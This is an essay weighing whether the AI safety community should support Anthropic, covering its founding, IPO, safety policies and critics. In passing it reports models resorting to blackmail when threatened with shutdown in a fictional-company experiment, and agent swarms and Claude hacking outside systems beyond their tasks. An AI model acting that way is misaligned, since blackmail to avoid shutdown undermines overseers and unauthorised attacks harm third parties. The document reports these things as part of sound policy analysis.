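# Should the AI safety community support Anthropic? The arguments and the evidence

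## Anthropic and the people who first supported it

Anthropic is an American company that trains large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and wanted people who took that danger seriously to help build it. Many people outside the company shared this fear and supported it. A few invested, some joined the staff, and others told talented engineers to apply.

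By late 2026 Anthropic was a public company worth more than a trillion dollars. It was also a frontier developer, meaning it trained AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The people who helped it no longer agree on whether they were right to. Some regard it as the most careful company in a dangerous industry and want it to lead. Others think it has made the danger worse. More than a hundred protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

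### From research group to listed company

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. At Anthropic he became chief executive and she became president. The investment site inter.capital names the other five co-founders as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group broke with OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It is hard to tell now how much each motive mattered, and most of the people who could tell have a stake in the answer.

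Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and it released its first Claude model in March 2023. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing, reports about 5,300 by 30 September 2026. Even if nobody had left, the people who worked there at the start of 2023 would make up less than 2 percent of the staff, so what they believed then is weak evidence about what employees believe now.

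Revenue grew faster than headcount. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports from the prospectus that revenue was $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of it comes from customers who use Claude to write software. The same prospectus shows a loss of $104 billion over nine months, which is less serious than it sounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its dangers, attributes the big first-half loss to notes Anthropic had issued to investors, which it had to book at a higher cost as the company's value rose. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the business itself took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that half-year.

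In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time (Fortune, 2026). On 1 June it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds of the public sale at about $93.5 billion, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. First-day reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) give a lower figure for the public sale, $81.3 billion, because the banks running it had not yet taken up their option on extra shares. Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June.

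Nolan puts the company's market value at the end of the first day at about $1.76 trillion. *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026), a wire report in Gulf News, gives $1.75 trillion at the close and $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares. The shares then fell below $83 over four trading days, according to Duprey's *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (2026). They had recovered to $91.88 by Friday 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). At that price, the company was worth roughly $1.7 trillion, based on the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure.

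Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, elects a majority of the board.

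### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, policy people, funders and forum writers who try to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of the researchers work at frontier developers, and others work at universities or small non-profits. The policy people draft bills and brief officials. A handful of rich donors pay for much of the non-profit work. Much of the community's debate is public and takes place on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

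The second of those sites belongs to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them came to rank AI among the most neglected risks humanity faces. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many of those also came from effective altruism. Three of the movement's largest funders were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested at the start. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whom a jury later convicted of fraud, invested afterwards.

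Anthropic's founders also have personal ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of its main grantmakers and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Yet she told an interviewer that year that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated, which irritated people in the movement who knew about these ties.

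Still, effective altruism and AI safety only partly overlap. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animal welfare, and plenty of AI safety researchers have never called themselves effective altruists. The label also doesn't predict what someone thinks of Anthropic, since many of the company's staff and some of its harshest critics come from effective altruism.

The AI safety community has no formal membership or elected leaders, so nobody can grant or withdraw support on its behalf. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. His remark doesn't show how common that belief is, because the researchers he knows are not a representative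 sample. Anthropic's critics don't speak for the community either, including the protesters on listing day, who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work.

### What counts as support

People who argue about "supporting Anthropic" often have different acts in mind, and the acts do different things.

Investing helped Anthropic most at the beginning, when it had little money and investments went straight to it. Someone who buys its shares on the Nasdaq today pays another shareholder, and the company gets nothing directly. It also has little need for the money, since Mowshowitz put its funds on hand at $131 billion even before the share sale. Shareholders still have a reason to want the company to do well, and that can influence what they say about it.

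When skilled people who care about the danger take jobs at Anthropic, they give it something it cannot easily buy with money. Their contribution depends on whether they do capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, or safety work, which makes them better understood, controlled or governed. The two overlap in practice, since a method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer to use and easier to sell. Employees usually become shareholders as well. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the staff's combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though individual holdings vary widely.

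People can recommend jobs at Anthropic without taking one themselves. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, has directed people to roles there for years. One adviser can influence dozens of careers. An adviser can also be selective, for example by recommending a team that studies how models work internally but not mentioning openings in sales.

Publicly endorsing Anthropic takes little effort and reaches many people. Journalists, legislators and undecided graduates take it as a sign that people who understand the danger trust the company with it. An endorsement can be narrow, as when someone praises the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which Anthropic sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous, but doubts that the company will stick to it. Political backing means taking Anthropic's side when governments write rules or choose suppliers.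 Supporters can also decide bill by bill whether to give it.

Silence about Anthropic's faults is the hardest form of support to observe. A researcher may hold back because friends work there, or because a future grant may come from someone who owns its shares. Another may sincerely believe that public criticism would mainly help a less careful rival. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the number of public critics is a poor measure of how many people have criticisms.

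People are willing to do some of these things and not others. Tallinn invested, though he hesitated because his money would signal approval. He has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he calls it a fair criticism that someone who fears the technology should not fund it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, had the chance to invest and declined. He did not want to appear to approve of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or gain a financial reason to think well of the company. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic as a researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety, and spoke at the protest two months later. Mowshowitz accuses the company of playing down the danger in its S-1, but in the same article he defends it against a charge that it hid its third-quarter results.

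### Net impact

Most of these choices depend on a judgement about Anthropic's net impact, which is the difference its existence makes to the risk of catastrophe. If P₁ is the probability of catastrophe in the actual world and P₀ is the probability in a world where nobody founded Anthropic, the net impact is P₀ − P₁. This is positive if Anthropic has reduced the risk, as its founders intended, and negative if it has increased it.

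P₀ is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The seven founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have made the company more careful or its models stronger. Google or OpenAI might now lead the field by a wide margin and feel able to slow down, or they might be racing each other just as hard, with fewer safety researchers at the frontier. Two people who accept every documented fact about Anthropic's conduct can therefore disagree about whether its effect has been positive or negative, because they imagine different worlds without it.

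Two people can also agree on what would have happened without Anthropic and still weigh its effects differently. Suppose both accept that Anthropic brought powerful AI forward by six months and that its research made rival companies' models somewhat easier to control. Someone who thinks the main technical problems are nearly solved will think the research was worth the lost time, while someone who thinks the field needs decades will think it lost six months and gained a false sense of progress. Anthropic's "race to the top" theory adds another possible benefit, that a careful company at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their safety standards. Someone who doubts that rivals respond that way will give this benefit no weight.

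Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies would write that about their own product, and a supporter can take it as candour. But Mowshowitz thought the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and was written to sound like a normal company's.

The effect of one more supporter can differ from the company's net impact. Tallinn argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start without him and Moskovitz. If he is right, a person could think the company harmful and still think his investment did little harm. His critics can answer that the names of safety-minded investors helped Anthropic recruit, which Tallinn himself finds plausible. Similarly, a safety researcher might reduce risk by joining a company even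 if the company's existence increases it.

Not everyone decides by this calculation. Dai does not want to take part personally in something he considers dangerous, and that reason would apply even if his refusal changed nothing.

### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases the first Claude model |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first version of its RSP |
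| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that Anthropic had pressed legislators to amend |
| January 2025 | Holden Karnofsky joins Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Anthropic adopts version 3 of the RSP |
| May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns over safety |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
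| 19 November 2026 | Shares begin trading; protesters in San Francisco demand a ban on RSI |

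## The case that Anthropic is the best frontier developer available

People who want Anthropic at the front of the field argue that somebody will build very powerful AI, and that Anthropic would take more care than the other companies that could. They seldom claim that building it is safe. Their argument has five steps: powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, it matters who leads, safety research needs access to frontier models, a leader's practices spread to its rivals, and governments listen to a leader. Each step depends on an assumption that people can reasonably reject, and many accept only some of the steps.

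Anthropic first stated this case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the same month as the first Claude release. Dario Amodei gave the current version in two essays in autumn 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Somebody will build it

In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that the computation used for the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, which now looks cautious.

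A reliable trend in AI progress doesn't show that progress would be just as fast without Anthropic. To conclude that, supporters have to assume that another developer would take its place with similar money, chips and talent. The money would probably have gone to other developers. It is less certain that they would have done equivalent research, because only a handful of companies have led and many of the others have followed them.

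Amodei still holds that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected to an earlier version of this argument, in which Amodei stated flatly that others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz read that as a commitment to racing. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because each leading company that continues on the grounds that others will gives those others more reason to continue.

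In September 2026, however, Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, partly by agreement and with government help. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. He still expects powerful AI to arrive, but he now treats how quickly it arrives as something companies and governments can choose.

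### Why it matters who leads

Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice, where the odds are fixed. His view assumes that careful work can lower the odds enough to matter.

*Core views* describes three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely good enough, and catastrophe from a safety failure is unlikely whichever developer leads. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and warn others. A careful leader matters most in the intermediate world. In the pessimistic world, a careful leader helps only if it recognises in time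 that it is in that world, and Anthropic warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

Nobody has shown which of these worlds we live in. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to get one. Fortune (2026) also quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Although a supporter can reply that it is better to have someone that frank in the job, Hubinger's remarks don't support the belief that good engineering will suffice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it.

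Supporters also have to assume that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and will stay that way. In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, the blogger awestover accepts that it is more careful, after years of criticising the company. He cites its safety-conscious staff and the sacrifices it makes to show that it cares. But he recommends Anthropic only to capabilities researchers who can't be persuaded to do other work, with Google DeepMind as their second choice.

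It is harder to be confident about the second half. Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting, describes how Amodei uses essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests" to lead the company. That may work well as long as he stays and means what he writes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the head of the winning company to decide how fast the industry should go.

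### Research on frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 why safety researchers need the largest models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles.
- Researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow.
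- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic added that buying access through another company's interface would not be enough. Researchers who want to retrain a model or trace its internal computations need the model itself.

A company that runs a popular model also learns things that outsiders can't easily learn. Amodei reports that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and that its trials of how much the models help with such work gave concerning results. Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's safety work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, questioned the method behind one of the company's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

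Some of Anthropic's best-known research did not require owning a frontier model. Its early progress in interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, included work on small language models. In 2025 its researchers put models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut them down, and many of the models resorted to blackmail. A member of the alignment-science team later explained that the aim was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). The experiment may well have done that, but a university group could have run much of it, since it included models from several other developers, which Anthropic tested from outside.

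This step therefore assumes that the extra knowledge outweighs the harm of adding one more competitor, and that safety researchers have no less harmful way to get it. Anthropic acknowledged the competition problem in *Core views*. It did not want its research to speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it also did not want careful researchers to be stuck with outdated systems. It generally did not publish its capabilities work. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

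In September 2026 Amodei compared studying alignment risks in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, those early years look less productive, and early access to the frontier was valuable mainly because it put Anthropic in position to study the much stronger models of 2026.

Under his proposal, embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. If every frontier developer admitted them, safety specialists could one day examine the strongest models without a safety-minded company having to build one. But checking a company's work is a narrower job than open-ended research, so they would replace only part of what Anthropic's own researchers do.

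### Do rivals copy Anthropic?

*Core views* says little about other companies. Matuschak, in the reading notes *Anthropic*, found it unpersuasive because it doesn't explain the incentives on Anthropic's founders and funders, or why rival labs would pay attention to the company's safety work. The closest it comes to an explanation is its suggestion that developers might invest more in alignment if they saw that it made models more valuable.

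Amodei's race to the top is an answer to the second complaint. He describes three ways it works. Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match them. And detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the whole industry. He gives most detail on recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

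This is plausible, and he is in a position to know. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim, which makes the public record a better test.

Anthropic's safety framework is the best-documented example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, credits it as the first of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged the others, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months, publishing in May 2024.

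Dubach's *Two Anthropics* offers another explanation, that large AI companies faced similar pressure from regulators and may have developed similar policies in parallel. The dates partly support this. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul meeting. Government pressure could account for many of the 11, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic moved first or why the later frameworks share so much of its structure. Anthropic probably influenced the frameworks' form and timing, but it is much less clear whether the industry would have had none without it.

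Biological safeguards are a weaker case of Anthropic influencing other companies. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, a tier of protections that includes classifiers that screen conversations for help with bioweapons. Anthropic says that some companies have since added similar classifiers. But those companies' models were becoming more dangerous at about the same time, and their own frameworks gave them a reason to respond. Competition has also worked against strict safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei himself says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological filters as a selling point against it.

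The embedded evaluators are the clearest example of one company responding to another. Amodei proposed them on 12 September 2026 and immediately committed Anthropic to them. Within hours, Sam Altman wrote that the idea was great and that OpenAI would do the same (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He named Amodei in the message, so the proposal almost certainly prompted it. But OpenAI also had its own reason to welcome inspectors, because the proposal followed an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. Altman had also only made a promise, which is easier than letting the evaluators in. Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators by November.

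Some practices have spread through law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic and GovAI both trace these requirements partly to the companies' voluntary policies. If they are right, Anthropic's most durable influence may be on law, because rivals have to obey it even if they don't respond to the market pressure that Amodei emphasises, such as competition for job candidates.

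It is unclear whether Anthropic needs to be in the lead to influence other companies. Amodei says a leader has more influence, though he concedes that a company can have some without leading. Dubach expects a leader to have less, because rivals have less reason to copy a company once it competes seriously with them for revenue. The evidence is thin and mixed. The safety frameworks spread when Anthropic was a small company behind OpenAI, but Altman made his promise when Anthropic was ahead. The frameworks are the stronger evidence, since the other companies actually published them.

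GovAI worries that rivals will use version 3 of the RSP, which loosened some of Anthropic's promises, as an excuse to weaken their own. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of safety frameworks should take that possibility just as seriously.

### A hearing in Washington

Anthropic's claim of access to government helped it recruit at least one person. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling a co-founder during his recruitment that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder disagreed, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and they trusted him. Vendrov had been leaning towards a contract at OpenAI, and he thinks this was the moment he decided to join Anthropic. He wrote the account from memory years later, and it doesn't show how useful the access was.

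By 2026 Amodei's views sounded closer to Vendrov's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared the political system to Treebeard, the ancient tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello while hobbits beg him to save his forest.

Anthropic does have ties to the US government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei writes that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he wrote this during a dispute with the Department of War, which later labelled the company a supply chain risk. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic's most powerful models offline. Officials accused the company of failing to honour an executive order on cybersecurity, while other sources told Axios that the trouble came from Anthropic's inability to communicate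 effectively with the White House (*They screwed us*, 2026). In September President Trump rejected the call for a slower pace and described its premise as a "sick conspiracy".

Later that month the White House agreed voluntary commitments with AI companies, which Amodei says encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. So the White House sometimes listens to Anthropic, but not reliably. Anthropic became the most valuable private AI company in late May 2026 and lost its fight with the White House within weeks, which casts doubt on supporters' assumption that political influence grows with commercial success. Anthropic seems to have done better in California. Amodei says that it played a key role in passing SB 53 when this was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger law than legislators passed.

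Influence also helps only if the company uses it for safety, and that was the subject of a public argument in October.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. On 19 October 2026 he criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of a federal AI bill it had drafted, and asked what kind of company it really was. He listed nine of its actions that he found hard to reconcile with a safety mission. Amodei replied on X two days later. He thanked Calvin, called the criticism constructive, and listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

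The table gives both lists as Mowshowitz recorded them. Amodei did not write his items as answers to Calvin's, so items in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| | Calvin: hard to square with a safety mission | Amodei: costly, and good for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building a team to design its own chips | Helping to pass SB 53 and other state laws |
| 2 | Making deals for $500 billion of computing power | Putting very strict biological safeguards on its models |
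| 3 | Letting Claude "lead" 26 percent of AI development tasks | Delaying the general release of its Mythos models |
| 4 | Spending massively on computation to speed up AI research | Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| 5 | Adopting version 3 of the RSP, which abandons promises to slow or stop on its own | Holding out in its dispute with the US defence department |
| 6 | Writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on the internal use of models | Supporting US export controls |
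| 7 | Telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders showed misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, then walking this back | Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control |
| 8 | Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" | Publishing extensive reports on its models and their risks |
| 9 | Giving Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law | Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund |

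Amodei called the chips, the computing deals and the use of AI in research ordinary business, and pointed out that they predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the new RSP and the compliance framework by saying the company needed flexibility. He took responsibility for the letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill, which he agreed Anthropic could have handled better. But he didn't think a company in its position should expect to avoid all mistakes, and he said his list far outweighed Calvin's.

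The facts about ordinary business mostly support him. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) dates from early August, a month before the pacing essay, and OpenAI had already unveiled its own chip by then. Calvin's figure for the computing deals was, if anything, too low. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's chip contracts at about $800 billion. It also reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, with less than a third going to serving customers. Research and development includes safety work, so these figures don't show how much went into speeding up AI research.

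Still, "ordinary business" is a strange defence for a company whose supporters value it for being different. It works better against a charge of hypocrisy than against Calvin's underlying worry that Anthropic behaves like its competitors on speed.

The Mythos delay is the most impressive entry on Amodei's own list. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners, who used the models to defend against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the company lost a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting. The delay helped, but only temporarily. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic itself described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly a match for Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a company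 from using a model for its own research, which is what several of Calvin's complaints were about.

Other entries are harder to count as sacrifices. Export controls serve national security, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The gift of stock may not have been Anthropic's idea. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), a Chinese trade report from July, OpenAI was already negotiating with the US government to put 5 percent of its equity into a public fund, and wanted Google and Anthropic to do the same. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were expensive and sees no sinister scheme behind them, but he suspects that other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them.

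Even a complete list of Anthropic's sacrifices would mainly show that the company is sincere. Its net impact depends on what those sacrifices achieved, and a company can give up a lot of revenue without improving safety much.

Two of the three mistakes Amodei admitted were communications with Congress, and the third, the remark about second place, was a response to the White House agreement. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) had already complained in September that Anthropic's answers about its models' cybersecurity incidents were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he asked for. Supporters want a safety-minded company to have access to government partly so that officials hear the truth about the danger, but by Amodei's own account, Anthropic has recently done worst in its communications with government.

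## The case that Anthropic makes the danger worse

Many of Anthropic's critics accept that its founders sincerely feared a catastrophe. They think the founders acted on that fear in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and they give four separate reasons:

- A strong extra competitor leaves less time for safety work.
- A company that safety-minded people trust makes the race respectable and draws careful people into it.
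- Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI and of China gets in the way of agreements that could slow everyone down.
- If alignment is very hard, safety work inside a racing company cannot succeed in time.

Only the argument about alignment requires deep pessimism. Someone can accept any of the others while believing only that more time and more cooperation would help. Amodei himself now says they would.

### Less time for safety work

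Safety depends on whether people learn how to control an AI system that could cause a catastrophe before anyone builds one. Anthropic's research may help them learn this sooner. But its models, and the competition they create, also speed up the development of such a system, and critics think this effect is larger.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to help train Claude to operate computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he lists three ways he thinks the company significantly accelerated the race: it pushed the frontier forward itself, pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and sped up China's progress through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. If he is right about distillation, Anthropic's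 refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies did not prevent it.

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy. Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that Anthropic's lead encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, so setting an example is a poor reason on its own to be first.

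The usual reply is that someone else would have taken Anthropic's place. Investors wanted powerful AI and researchers could build it, so without Anthropic the same money would have gone to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, companies that might have fought regulation harder.

This is a good reply about money, and Tallinn says much the same about his own investment, but it is weaker about people. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, says that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gives no source for the number. But if there are many such people, no rival would have had their labour, and without Anthropic the race would have been slower by roughly what they added. So the reply reduces the harm that critics can blame on the company but probably doesn't remove it.

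### The founders' record at OpenAI

A long 2025 essay on LessWrong, by a writer who had come to regret supporting Anthropic, set out the history behind the argument about lost time. It called the company's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists", people who said they put safety first but repeatedly chose to speed up AI.

Much of the evidence predates Anthropic. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. By one count, in three years the team multiplied its training data by a hundred, the size of its models by a thousand and the computation it used by ten thousand. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which drew competitors' attention to the gains from building larger models. Amodei and Tom Brown also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare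 a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. The method makes models better behaved, but it also made them much easier to sell.

The author rejects three justifications for this work:

- **Progress was inevitable.** The author answers that no other company was prepared to train on text at that scale. Google had invented the underlying design, but its head of AI research could not persuade executives to invest more heavily even after GPT-3.
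- **OpenAI could build powerful models first and then take its time making them safe.** But each paper and demonstration alerted competitors, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 sooner than Amodei wanted.
- **Scaling early would use up spare computing power, so that progress came gradually and not in one dangerous jump.** The author replies that anyone who wants to race can say this, and that Altman later sought huge investments in new chip factories, which would create more computing power to use up.

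The author guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

This is a serious charge, but most of it doesn't count towards Anthropic's net impact, because GPT-3 and the scaling laws would exist even if nobody had founded Anthropic. The history is better evidence about the founders' judgement. It also weakens their claim that others would have raced anyway, since they did so much to start the race.

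The author concedes that the essay overstates its case somewhat, since people outside the safety community, including the researcher Ilya Sutskever, also directed OpenAI's scaling. The author also skips the details of Anthropic's safety research because they have seen nothing groundbreaking in it and doubt that anyone can keep human-level AI under control. The essay's harshest conclusion, that nothing Anthropic did later could make up for the lost time, therefore depends partly on pessimism about alignment, though its account of what happened at OpenAI does not.

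An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong. The employee distrusted two of the people the essay relied on, including the journalist Karen Hao, whose book supplied much of the OpenAI history, but thought the essay too one-sided to answer point by point, which leaves readers little to assess. Others offered specific corrections, including that Bankman-Fried had not taken part in Anthropic's first funding round and that the 80,000 Hours job board listed only Anthropic roles with some connection to safety. The author also learned that Anthropic's staff had talked to senators about a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the essay had criticised Amodei for opposing late. None of these corrections affects the essay's account of how OpenAI scaled its models.

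### A respectable race

The 2025 essay says it would have been better if people at Meta who openly favor speed had scaled up GPT, because then "we could at least know where we stand". When people famous for worrying about AI build it, others conclude that doing so must be defensible. Engineers who would have turned down an ordinary technology company apply to theirs. Politicians and journalists see worried experts keep working and assume that the danger is manageable. Wei Dai had this in mind when he declined to invest for fear of appearing to approve.

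In a 2025 essay, Samin compares Anthropic's reputation to OpenAI's non-profit structure, which also once attracted idealistic staff. The essay describes a pattern in which founders voice fears about safety, recruit people and raise money based on those fears, and then come to depend on large technology companies for computing power.

Vendrov's experience shows how this can happen. He joined Anthropic in late 2022 expecting to help decide how its models could benefit people. By November, Vendrov recalls, he had found that most of those decisions were already made and that the company was pursuing uses like customer support to bring in revenue and train bigger models. Its alignment research didn't make sense to him either. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders took criticism well, so he suppressed his doubts. In December, still unhappy, he blamed his own failure to win any of the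 arguments. This is one account, by a junior employee who stayed for months, but a company whose staff nobody respected could not have led him to suppress his doubts this way.

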